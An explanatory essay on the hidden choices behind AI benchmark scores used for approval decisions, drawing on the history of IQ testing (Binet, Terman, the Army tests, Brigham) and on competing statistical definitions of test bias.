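# Hidden assumptions in benchmark scores used to grade or approve AI systems

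## What does a benchmark score claim, and where can assumptions enter?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, one of the best known, consists of grade-school math word problems. The system writes a short answer to each problem, a program compares the answer with a stored solution, and the score is the percentage of matches. Hundreds of benchmarks work in roughly this way, on subjects from computer code to medicine to the refusal of dangerous requests.

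In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) write that managers use benchmark scores to pick a model for a job, regulators use them to judge whether a model is ready for use, and journalists use them to report on progress. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one safety benchmark, adds that procurement guidelines also use the scores, and that people rarely check what the scores measure. A decision to release, buy, license or restrict an AI system is a *gate* if it depends on a test result. Gates for people have long relied on examinations and IQ tests, and psychologists have argued for a century about whether they are fair.

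The difference between two AI systems' benchmark scores depends partly on the test. Somebody picked the questions, wrote the answer key, decided how much each part should count and set the pass mark. Other equally defensible choices can reverse the result. Scores appeal to people who have to grade or approve AI systems because every system faces the same questions and the same arithmetic, so a difference in scores looks like a plain fact about the systems.

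### What the number is evidence for

Each question or task in a benchmark is an *item*. The *construct* is the quality that the makers of a test want to measure, such as reading comprehension, reasoning or safety. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so people use tests to measure it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes GSM8K in these terms. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the stored answer.

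A score of 92 per cent on a set of word problems records how many of them a system solved. That the system reasons well about mathematics is an inference from the score, and *construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports that inference. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) ties validity to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without specifying both. A high GSM8K score may be decent evidence that a system can help a ten-year-old with homework but poor evidence that it can check an engineer's calculations.

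Some measurement specialists use a stricter definition of validity. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, distinguish scoring from measuring. Anyone can mark 100 models on 1,000 questions and rank them, but the ranks measure something only if the numbers correspond to a real property of the models. They follow the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in results. On this view, a test is either valid or not, and evidence changes only what people know about its validity. If "reasoning" in language models turned out to be several unrelated skills, no test of reasoning could be valid by Borsboom's definition, however well its scores predicted useful work. The looser definition is probably enough for a buyer who needs a system for one job. A regulator who wants to call a system "safe"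 in untested situations will find it harder to avoid asking whether safety is a real attribute that causes the differences in test results.

Benchmark makers often leave both questions open. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4 per cent offered some evidence of construct validity. A benchmark whose makers never reported a validity check may still measure what they hoped, although its users have no particular reason to think so. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they conclude from such figures that many benchmarks are "largely useless".

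### Seven choices behind a score

The first choice is the construct, meaning what the benchmark is supposed to measure, and its name can mislead. *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) reports on a workshop held by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, where researchers showed almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system, or whether there is any such thing. A label can also mislead when everyone understands it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models and found that the ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A buyer who picked the top BBQ scorer as the least prejudiced model might therefore have picked one that was only good at reasoning.

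Assumptions can also enter through the choice of items, which are always a sample from a much larger number of possible questions. Benchmark makers often borrow items from human examinations. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that students can work with easily by hand. A benchmark that reuses these problems also keeps their easy arithmetic. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's success on them would not predict its success with larger numbers, where language models have struggled.

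An answer key for offensive language is more open to debate than one for arithmetic. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of how often models produce toxic text, relies on an automated rating service, the Perspective API, to decide which outputs are toxic. Branford and Kraft describe how this service became the accepted standard despite its known biases. If it rates a harmless phrase as abuse, every model that uses the phrase gets a worse score.

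The scoring rule turns answers into marks. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3 per cent of benchmarks used exact matching and 21.1 per cent required a structured output format. A model that finds the right answer but formats it wrongly gets zero, the same as one that answers incorrectly. The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each item on any attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its average score is 20 per cent, but it scores about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰) under a rule that gives credit if any of ten attempts succeeds. The ten-attempt rule suits an analyst worried about an attacker who will keep trying, but the average is more useful to someone who will ask only once.

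A *composite score* combines several scores into one number by a formula, which has to contain weights that set how much each score counts. *Weights*, a chapter on building an index from 27 indicators, observes that even "unweighted" indicators carry implicit weights. For example, if a test has 50 algebra items and 10 geometry items, a plain count of correct answers gives algebra five times the influence of geometry. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports an average F1 score (a common measure of classification accuracy) of 0.89 when every case counts equally and 0.84 when every forest type counts equally, because the classifiers did worse on the rare types.

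There is a condition under which the plain count loses nothing. In the Rasch model, a standard tool of test theory, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability θ and the item's difficulty β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Truong and Koyejo give the proof that, if this model holds, the total number of correct answers contains all the information about ability in the responses. If some items separate strong systems from weak ones better than others do, the plain count discards information. An evaluator can test whether the model fits.

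A score's meaning depends on its scale. Publishers of human tests usually base the scale on a *norm group*, the people whose results fix what counts as an average or a high score. When Buros, an American centre, reviews a published test, one question is how well the norm group represents the intended population in age, geography, cultural background and disabilities. The norm group for an AI system tends to be whichever other models somebody happened to run, so a "top tenth" ranking means little unless the reader knows which models those were. Human ratings of difficulty are also an uncertain basis for a scale. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analysed the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and reported that the question writers' difficulty labels were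 only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

NIST also separates two meanings of an accuracy score, which can refer to performance on the exact questions in the test or on all similar questions. Results can show a clear difference between two models on the test questions but not on all similar questions, because the broader comparison must also account for chance in which questions were included.

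The last place where assumptions can enter is the *cut-off*, the score at which the decision changes. NCME describes setting cut-offs as a structured process that is "often judgment-based". Setting a pass mark of 75 for software that sorts hospital patients by urgency involves a judgment about how much worse it is to approve a bad system than to reject a good one. Hardly anyone would make the same judgment about software that recommends films, so a pass mark of 75 would need a different justification there.

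### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who call a test neutral may mean that everyone goes through the same procedure, that the test has no systematic error against any group, or that its design involves no value judgement. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about benchmarks.

Standardisation means testing everyone by the same procedure. Without it, a gap between two scores might come from more helpful instructions or a more lenient marker. Benchmarks can be standardised very well, since a computer can present identical text to every model and mark every answer by one rule.

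A test given identically to everyone can still produce systematic error, which NCME defines as error that consistently raises or lowers the scores of all test-takers or some subset, for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, if a mathematics test is full of long English sentences, pupils who are still learning English lose marks because of their reading, even though every pupil gets the same paper and the same amount of time. Adding more items of the same kind will not help, because the error runs in one direction and does not average out. Repeating the test will not help either, because a benchmark can give the same score each time while covering too little of its construct, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out.

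Treating test-takers differently can sometimes correct systematic error. A large-print paper for a pupil with poor eyesight changes the procedure without changing what the test is meant to measure. AI systems can similarly need different treatment because they can be sensitive to the wording of instructions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls for the same marking criteria for all models but not always the same prompt. An evaluator trying to find out what a model can do learns little from a prompt that works badly with that model.

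Defenders of identical prompts fairly object that tailoring prompts to each model invites favouritism. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts for one model and two for another has biased the comparison, perhaps without noticing. The guidance partly addresses this by telling evaluators to adjust prompts on one set of items, report results on a separate set, and record what they tried.

Every test involves value judgements, even if it measures without error. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli discuss the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by income, education and life expectancy. Choosing those three dimensions was a normative decision, and so was giving them equal importance. Both decisions would remain even if the index used perfect data and had no error that disadvantaged any country. Similarly, even if an examination measures knowledge of French law perfectly, somebody had to decide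 that French law was the thing worth knowing.

A value judgement in a test is a reason to ask who made it and for what purpose. There may be a good answer, such as that the candidates want to practise in Paris. Branford and Kraft open by calling benchmarks "not neutral tools of evaluation". This is true of every benchmark if it means that benchmarks contain value judgements, but the claim that a particular benchmark has a systematic error needs evidence about that benchmark.

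### One test, two weightings

Suppose a test of public affairs knowledge has 70 questions about one country and 30 about the rest of the world. Two models take it under identical conditions, and nobody disputes the answer key.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| One country's affairs (70 items) | 90% | 70% |
| Rest of the world (30 items) | 50% | 82% |
| Score if all items count equally | 78 | 73.6 |
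| Score if the two parts count equally | 70 | 76 |

If every item counts equally, X scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 and Y scores 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 82 = 73.6. If the two parts count equally, each score is the average of the two percentages, so X scores 70 and Y scores 76. With the same answers and a cut-off of 75, only X passes under the first method and only Y passes under the second.

For other weightings, let *w* be the share of the score that depends on the one country's affairs. X then scores 50 + 40*w* and Y scores 82 − 12*w*. With a cut-off of 75, X passes only if *w* is at least 0.625, and Y only if *w* is at most about 0.583. Between those values both fail. For example, a 60:40 split gives X 74 and Y 74.8. With a cut-off of 70, both models would pass under either method in the table, so the choice between those methods would not change the result.

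The right weighting depends on what the score is for. A town hall in the one country, whose residents ask mostly about domestic matters, has good reason to count items equally. An international aid agency does not, and it might also object to weighting the parts equally, because that still gives a single country half the score. Kovacic says in *Weighting methods*, a European Commission training course on composite indicators, that no scheme fits every case and that stakeholders may disagree about the choice.

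Both models went through the same procedure. Whether 78 is systematically too high for X depends on what the score is said to measure. It is too high as a measure of "knowledge of world affairs", but it may be about right as a measure of usefulness to the town hall.

The example uses convenient numbers. The effect of a change in weights equals the weight moved times the gap between the parts, so moving 20 points of weight lowers X's score by 0.2 × 40 = 8 points and raises Y's by 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. The score of a model that did equally well on both parts would not change. In practice, the size of the problem depends on how unevenly real systems perform across the parts, which varies. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) grouped the items of 19 benchmarks into subdomains and removed some items from the over-represented ones. Accuracy shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a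 set of biomedical questions, but stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

Model rankings in *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of 40 models for genetic data, depend little on how its tasks are weighted. Its 100 tasks fall into 13 categories, and the rankings from weighting tasks equally and weighting categories equally had a correlation of 0.988. The same five models came top both ways, though two of them swapped places. That swap hardly matters in a research comparison, but it would matter more if only the higher-ranked of the two could win a contract.

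## What was built into IQ tests?

Psychologists made similar choices for intelligence tests long before anyone ranked AI models. From 1905 on, they decided which tasks counted as signs of intelligence, whom to compare each test-taker with, and which group differences to treat as faults in the test. Enough of their writing survives to show how those decisions affected the scores.

### A test for French schools

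In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on Parisian schoolchildren who could not keep up in class. The commission wanted special classes for these children and needed a way to decide who should go. Minton (1998) describes how Binet and a physician, Théodore Simon, built a scale to do this. They tried out small tasks on "normal" children and on children whom adults already thought backward, and kept thirty tasks that separated the two groups. The tasks ranged in difficulty from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between abstract words such as boredom and weariness.

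A task therefore stayed in the test only if its results agreed with a judgement somebody had already made about the children. That is reasonable for a tool meant to sort pupils, but it also built the schools' idea of ability into the test. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, still had good reasons for wanting a fixed procedure. He complained that the typical physician "listens a great deal to the parents and questions the child very little". He also expected parents to praise the child's cleverness if they wanted a place in the regular school, and to coach the child to fail if they wanted free board in an institution.

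Binet took the result to describe only the child's present state, and declined to say whether a low level was inborn or could improve. He wrote that the scale "does not permit the measure of the intelligence", because one mind cannot be laid against another like a ruler against a line. The scale ranked children, which he thought was enough for practical purposes.

He gave judgement the first place in intelligence and treated memory as separate, partly because a girl he was studying, whom he classed as an imbecile, had a far better memory than he did. He also believed that he had succeeded in "completely disregarding the acquired information of the subject", since the child never had to read or write. That is hard to accept, because some tasks relied on things a child learns from other people. One was to tell a piece of chocolate from a cube of white wood by sight. Another was to say what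 one should do when a person who has given offence comes to apologise.

In 1908 Binet and Simon rearranged the tasks by age. If at least 75 per cent of six-year-olds passed a task, they placed it at the six-year level. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. Binet's American translators wrote "mental age" instead, which Minton thinks implied an orderly progression that Binet had not intended.

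### Goddard, Terman and inborn intelligence

Henry Goddard, who directed research at a New Jersey institution for people with intellectual disabilities, brought the scale to the United States. His most quoted result comes from the Ellis Island immigration station in New York, where 83 per cent of the Jews, 80 per cent of the Hungarians, 79 per cent of the Italians and 87 per cent of the Russians in his sample tested as "feeble-minded".

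*Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (Snyderman and Herrnstein, 1983) re-examines Goddard's report. Goddard tested 178 steerage passengers after excluding everyone who looked obviously feeble-minded or normal. He wrote that he was not trying to estimate the percentage of feeble-minded people in any nationality, although he thought the true figure for steerage passengers would be only a little lower than the one in his sample. He considered a poor environment a likelier cause of the low scores than heredity.

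Goddard's test itself also overstated how many people were feeble-minded. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, estimated in 1916 that about half of a group of adults who scored as low-normal on his own test would have counted as feeble-minded on Goddard's.

Terman's test, the Stanford-Binet, became the American standard. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Lewis Terman*, he removed several of Binet's items, added new ones, and adopted the German psychologist William Stern's idea of an intelligence quotient:

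IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

A ten-year-old with a mental age of eight had an IQ of 80. In March 1937, Time magazine reported that about 250,000 people had taken the Stanford-Binet in the previous year, including schoolchildren and inmates of juvenile institutions.

Binet had left the cause of a low score open, but Terman assumed that mental tests measure native ability. The biographical entry *Terman, Lewis Madison* links this assumption to the influence of his teacher, G. Stanley Hall. In his 1916 manual, Terman discussed low-scoring children whose results he thought typical of Mexican, Indigenous and Black families, and called their dullness "racial, or at least inherent in the family stocks". A National Academy of Sciences memoir quotes a 1932 credo in which he still believed that environment would never fully account for the gap between Black and white Americans' scores.

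No item on the Stanford-Binet could separate inheritance from upbringing. A child who fails to define a word may have a poor memory for words or may never have heard that one, and the mark is the same. Separating the two requires a different kind of study, such as a comparison of twins or adopted children. Such studies later found that genes do contribute to differences between individuals. But *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996) points out that the estimates apply only within the range of environments that the studied population lives in. The report came from a task force that the American Psychological Association set up to establish what all sides could accept.

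Terman's norm group also involved an assumption. In *The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale*, Terman, Lyman and colleagues reported results from 1,000 "non-selected" children. The testers chose schools in places of average social status, but did not pick out bright or dull pupils within them. In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, Terman left the results of foreign-born children out of the calculation, so when a foreign-born child took the finished test, the examiner compared that child with an average that included no foreign-born children.

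### How an IQ is computed today

Dividing one age by another works badly for adults, because scores stop rising with age and birthdays do not. Modern tests compare each person with others of about the same age instead. If *x* is the number of points a person earned, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) in the norm group, then

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

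The mean of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. About 95 per cent of people score between 70 and 130. Publishers often convert raw scores to percentile ranks and then to this scale, which gives the same result as rescaling the raw scores directly if the raw scores follow the normal curve.

Suppose a woman earns 60 points on an IQ test. If her norm group has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, her IQ is 115. If the publisher had recruited a group with a mean of 55 and the same standard deviation, the same 60 points would give her an IQ of 107.5. An IQ describes a person's position relative to a particular group, so an IQ of zero would not mean "no intelligence", and a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70.

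The scale also hides changes in the whole population's performance, because publishers set the average back to 100 whenever they collect a new norm group. James Flynn, a political scientist, showed in the 1980s that performance had been rising by about three points a decade since testing began. Neisser and colleagues point out that people who score 100 on a new test would average about 106 on norms twenty years old. Someone who scores 73 on the old norms might well score 67 on the new ones, which matters if a school or court uses 70 as a cut-off.

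Flynn doubted that intelligence had risen so fast. In 1952, 0.38 per cent of Dutch test-takers had IQs above 140, but by 1982 the share was 9.12 per cent on the same norms. He saw no sign of the cultural renaissance he would have expected from so many geniuses. Others attributed the gains to better nutrition or a more complicated daily life, and the task force left the question unresolved. The gains were largest on tests designed to be free of cultural influence, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of abstract pattern puzzles. Scores on those tests seem to depend more on people's surroundings than the test makers had hoped.

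### The Army tests

When the United States entered the First World War, the psychologist Robert Yerkes saw an opportunity to test recruits in huge numbers. *Inventing The SAT* (Owen, 1984) recounts how Yerkes, Terman, Goddard and others produced two tests that the army could use to assign men to jobs. Alpha was a written test, and Beta was a pictorial one for men who could not read. Almost two million men took one or the other.

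Some Alpha questions tested knowledge of American life. One asked whether Crisco is a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product (it is a cooking fat). Another asked whether Christy Mathewson was famous as a writer, an artist, a baseball player or a comedian. A farmhand from Calabria who had arrived two years earlier could have got both wrong even if he was as intelligent as anyone else taking the test.

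Beta removed the need for English but kept many of the other assumptions. In one part, the recruit had to draw in what was missing from a picture, such as the net on a tennis court or the horn on a phonograph. He also had to be comfortable with a pencil. Neisser and colleagues describe a later study by Robert Serpell that shows how much this can matter. Serpell asked Zambian and English children to reproduce patterns. The Zambian children did better with wire, the medium they knew best, and the English children did better with pencil and paper. The two groups did equally well with clay.

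In 1921 a researcher named Myers compared men's Beta scores with their results in an army educational programme. Many of the men who spoke a foreign language did better in the programme than their scores had predicted, so the supposedly language-free test had underrated them. On six of Alpha's eight parts, the most common score was zero, which means those parts were too hard to tell many of the men apart.

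The tests were defensible for their intended purpose. An officer who needed to find a clerk quickly had some use for a test of whether a man could follow instructions in English and was familiar with American life. The score becomes misleading when someone treats it as a measure of innate ability.

### Brigham and the Immigration Act

Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the Army tests, concluded in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) that the tests measured innate intelligence and that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were inferior to "Nordic" ones from the north. He wanted the United States to admit only Nordic immigrants.

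Brigham's data showed that the longer immigrants had lived in the United States, the better they scored, and those who had been there for more than twenty years matched the native-born. The obvious explanation is that people learn English and American habits. Brigham argued instead that the more recent immigrants had been less intelligent on arrival. He reasoned that learning could not explain the rise because scores rose as much on Beta, which involved no language, as on Alpha. But that assumes the point in dispute, that Beta required no American experience.

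Many of his contemporaries noticed this. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits pointed out in *Brains and the immigrant* that the highest-scoring nationalities came from countries with good schools. Edwin Boring, who had helped run the Army tests, listed five other explanations and wrote that "the chances are that he is wrong". Horace Mann Bond, a Black educator whose 1924 review appears in Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*, urged every Black student to learn how the tests worked to resist their misuse.

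In 1930 Brigham published a review of the evidence in which he called his own study "without foundation". He argued that a test in English could compare only people who had had equal opportunities to learn English. He also concluded that he should not have added the parts of the Army tests into a single scale, because they did not measure the same thing. This second criticism is about composite scores, and it would have applied even if every recruit had grown up speaking English.

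By then the Immigration Act of 1924 had been law for six years. It based national quotas on the 1890 census, which kept out many southern and eastern Europeans because most immigrants from those regions had arrived later. Whether the tests influenced the Act is disputed.

The psychologist Leon Kamin argued in 1974 that intelligence test results had influenced the US immigration law of 1924. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould agreed, writing in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that the congressional debates "continually invoke the army data". Kamin pointed to test results in the committee papers and to a witness who told senators that Brigham's book was the most important ever written on the subject.

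Snyderman and Herrnstein searched the record and found very little about intelligence testing. The Act's 32 sections do not mention intelligence. The Army results come up only once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, so Gould was wrong to write "continually", and an opponent of the bill rebutted them the same day. Senator LeBaron Colt, the committee's chairman, heard Kamin's witness politely but told him that "we can not take them as a real test". Congress called none of the leading testers to testify.

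Snyderman and Herrnstein admit that their review of the committee hearings was not exhaustive, and Herrnstein was a prominent defender of IQ testing. The debates also record what members chose to say, which may differ from what they had read. Terman was willing to apply tests to immigration, and in 1922 he called for a minimum mental standard for immigrants from every country. But Congress had already passed national quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book, so it did not need his work to restrict immigration. The evidence probably supports no more than the physicist Jeremy Bernstein's guess that the tests let some people do with a better conscience what they would have done anyway.

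The tests had more direct effects in schools and institutions. In 1924 the psychologist Fred Kuhlman wrote that they "decide the fate of thousands of human beings every year" (quoted in Facing History & Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores*).

### Which gaps the test makers removed

Neisser and colleagues report that test makers constructed most standard intelligence tests to give males and females the same average score. This is possible because each sex does better on some tasks. Men lead on mental rotation (picturing an object from another angle) by about 0.9 standard deviations, while women lead on tasks such as listing synonyms by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations.

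Suppose a test averages two tasks, one on which men lead by 0.9 and one on which women lead by 0.9. The overall gap is zero. With the same answers, men would lead by (2 × 0.9 − 0.9) / 3 = 0.3 if the first task counted twice, and women would lead by 0.3 if the second did.

The usual example is the 1937 revision of the Stanford-Binet. Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill dropped a few trial tasks that showed large sex differences because they thought the tasks were probably unfair. Grégoire (2024), in *Intellectual Differences Between Boys and Girls, 35 Years of Evolution in France*, confirms that both Terman and David Wechsler, author of the main rival tests, dropped tasks they considered unfair to one sex. Grégoire, who has advised on several editions of the Wechsler tests, calls the effect of dropping them marginal.

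He has a fair case. The test designers seem to have removed a small difference between the sexes, and a large one would have been harder to remove. On the 1916 Stanford-Binet, girls were already slightly ahead from age 5 to 13, and boys were ahead only at 14. Seven of the eleven parts of Wechsler's first scale came from the US Army, which had no obvious reason to balance the sexes in a test for selecting men. The 1981 French edition of Wechsler's children's test still showed boys ahead by 0.19 of a standard deviation, or nearly 3 IQ points, while the editions since 2005 show no significant gap.

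Terman and Merrill did not balance the test by race or class as they had by sex. The 1937 norm group consisted of 3,184 native-born white people, so they had no Black children's results to balance. They did know the fathers' occupations, but they kept the items that produced differences in average IQ between occupational groups. They published those differences as findings about children, although they had treated large sex differences as a sign that something was wrong with the task.

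Some of this has a technical excuse, because no set of positive weights can make two groups' averages equal if one group scores lower on every task. But Latino children in the United States typically do better on the non-verbal parts of the English-language Wechsler test than on the verbal parts, so shifting weight to the non-verbal parts would raise their IQs. Comparing group averages does not by itself prove that a test is fair or biased. Terman and Merrill still had to decide for themselves which groups should have equal averages before they could tell a bad item from a good one.

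### What the tests have in common

Brigham's worry about adding up unlike things applies to any IQ, which combines scores on vocabulary, puzzles, memory and more. The best answer to it is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman had offered an explanation in 1904, a year before Binet's scale, as Brody (1976) notes. Here are some invented correlations of the kind he worked with, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one:

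| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | | |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Repeating digits | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Spearman supposed that one hidden factor, *g*, underlies all the tests. In this example, vocabulary correlates 0.8 with *g*, arithmetic 0.7, puzzles 0.6 and digits 0.5. Multiplying any two of these numbers gives the correlation between those two tests, such as 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for vocabulary and arithmetic, so the four numbers reproduce all six correlations in the table. The correlations between tests can also be used to calculate each test's correlation with *g*. For vocabulary, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. Squaring a test's correlation with *g* gives the share of its variation that *g* accounts for, and these shares average 43.5 per cent here. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li,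 2023) reports that the figure can be nearly half for real IQ scores.

Real correlation tables are rarely so tidy. Suppose two verbal tests correlate 0.6 with each other, two spatial tests also correlate 0.6 with each other, and every verbal test correlates 0.3 with every spatial one. No single factor can produce this pattern. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone preferred to explain such tables by several distinct abilities. Here, a verbal ability and a spatial ability that correlate 0.5 with each other fit every number exactly. But so does a *g* that accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in each test, plus a verbal and a spatial factor that each account for another 30 per cent in their own pair. It is therefore impossible to tell from the correlations alone which description is right.

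Gould based his attack on this. He charged that Spearman's followers had treated a statistic as a real thing in the head, and that *g* disappears if one uses Thurstone's method. He added that the positive correlations could come from inheritance, upbringing or both.

John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data, thought that Gould had misunderstood the method. Thurstone later allowed the separate abilities in his model to correlate, and when they do, a general factor reappears one level above them. Carroll's own scheme has three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and skills on particular tasks at the bottom. Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of *g*, replied that hardly anyone held the view Gould attacked. He argued that scientists routinely infer unseen quantities from correlations, and that *g* is linked to things outside the tests,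 such as reaction times.

Carroll was right that *g* is more than an artifact of one calculation, but neither reply shows that it has a single cause. Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, proved that the same correlations appear if each test draws on a random sample of many small, unrelated abilities. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues reproduced them with a model in which separate abilities help one another grow. Neisser and colleagues listed four accounts of what *g* is, from mental energy to a statistical regularity, and found no full agreement on any of them. The same mathematics would extract a *g* from AI models' scores just as readily, and would also leave open whether it has a single cause.

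There is strong evidence that *g* does not depend on the details of a test battery, provided that the battery samples widely from the usual kinds of task. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues studied 436 adults who had taken three separate batteries and found that the general factors from the three batteries correlated almost perfectly.

Cultures and experts differ on what "intelligence" means, so some researchers would rather study *g*. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li object that *g* helps only at the top of Carroll's three levels, and that somebody still has to decide which abilities matter. Neisser and colleagues describe a study of men who bet on harness races. The most skilled reasoned as if they were using a model with up to seven interacting variables, yet their success did not correlate with their IQs. A psychologist has to decide whether to count that skill as intelligence and include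 it in the test battery, or treat it as a special talent and leave it out.

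## When is a test biased, and are IQ and admissions tests biased?

A gap between two groups' average scores, like those Terman and Merrill had to interpret, neither proves nor rules out bias. If one driving school gives its pupils twice as many lessons as another, its pupils should do better on the driving test, and equal averages would be a reason to suspect the test. Equal averages can also hide bias. If nurses who trained abroad know more about medicines than nurses who trained at home, but lose marks because the exam uses convoluted English, both groups could get the same average even though the exam underrates the nurses who trained abroad.

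Detecting bias therefore requires information besides the group averages, such as how the test-takers later did at college or at work. Test bias became an urgent question in the United States after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by larger employers and by institutions that received federal money. Within about ten years, according to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), researchers had proposed more than a dozen mathematical definitions of a fair test and found that many of them conflict.

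### Definitions based on later success

The best-known definition comes from *Test Bias* (1966) by T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT, an American college admissions test. Cleary called a test biased if it consistently over- or under-predicts a group's later results, which psychologists now call *predictive bias*. To check for it, a researcher fits one line predicting college grades from test scores for all students, then sees whether one group's actual grades tend to fall above or below it. Under-prediction is the more obvious injustice, because the group's members would do better than the admissions office expects.

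The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a college could follow Cleary's rule and still turn away a group with many capable members. He wanted colleges to set cut-offs so that each group's share of places matched its share of the people who could succeed. If 50 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another could succeed, the two groups' acceptance rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

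In *Bias in Selection*, Cole argued that applicants who would succeed if admitted should have the same chance of admission whatever their group. She also noted that if a college selects by predicted grades and the test predicts poorly for one group, the college sets a higher cut-off for them, so the test's weakness makes it harder for that group's members to get in.

Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups take a pass-fail test, and somebody knows who would succeed at college:

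| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 50 | 80 |
| Would succeed and pass the test | 40 | 64 |
| Would not succeed but pass the test | 15 | 6 |
| All who pass | 55 | 70 |

The three definitions give different verdicts on the same figures in the table. The test is fair by Cole's definition, because 80 per cent of the applicants who would succeed pass it in each group. It is unfair to group B by Thorndike's, because group B has 80 applicants who would succeed but only 70 passes, while group A has 50 who would succeed and 55 passes. It is biased in favour of group A by Cleary's, because only 73 per cent of the group A applicants who pass would succeed, compared with 91 per cent in group B.

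In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington expressed the definitions in a common form, using correlations between group membership, test score and later success. Suppose group membership correlates 0.2 with success, and test score correlates 0.5 with success. Under Cleary's rule, group membership should not help predict success once you know a person's score. Group must then be related to success only through the score, so 0.2 must equal the correlation between group and score times 0.5, which makes that correlation 0.4.

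Cole's rule reverses this. Once you know whether a person would succeed, knowing their group should not help you predict their score. Any link between group and score must therefore come through success, so its size is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Thorndike's rule requires the gap in scores to equal the gap in success. Darlington also listed the simplest requirement, that the groups have equal average scores.

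| Definition | "Fair" correlation of group with score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 80 |
| Thorndike | 0.2 | 40 |
| Cole | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 20 |
| Equal averages | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes two groups of equal size and a scale with a standard deviation of 100 points. As Hutchinson and Mitchell note, the definitions can be translated exactly into correlations only under conditions such as normally distributed variables. The definitions disagree even when those conditions don't hold. The first three agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or the groups are equally successful.

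The rules conflict more when the test predicts success less well. If the test correlated only 0.25 with success, Cleary's rule would require a correlation of 0.8 between group and score, and Cole's would require 0.05. If the test's correlation with success were below 0.2, no test could satisfy Cleary's rule. Thorndike's figure always lies between the other two, but Darlington doubted that a compromise would satisfy anybody, since psychometricians do not usually choose definitions that way. He preferred to make colleges state openly how much they valued admitting members of a particular group and add that amount to the prediction.

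Choosing between these rules largely means choosing whose interests to protect. Cleary's rule suits a college that wants the students with the highest grades, while Cole's suits the capable applicant. Cole wrote in 2001 that some thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

### Measuring everyone in the same way

All of these definitions except equal averages depend on what happens after the test. *Measurement invariance* instead requires that a test measure the same thing on the same scale in every group, so that two people of equal ability have the same expected score whichever group they come from. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, argue that this is the better definition of an unbiased test. They build on a proof by the psychometrician Roger Millsap that, if the groups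 differ in the ability measured, a test cannot satisfy both this definition and Cleary's except in some unusual cases.

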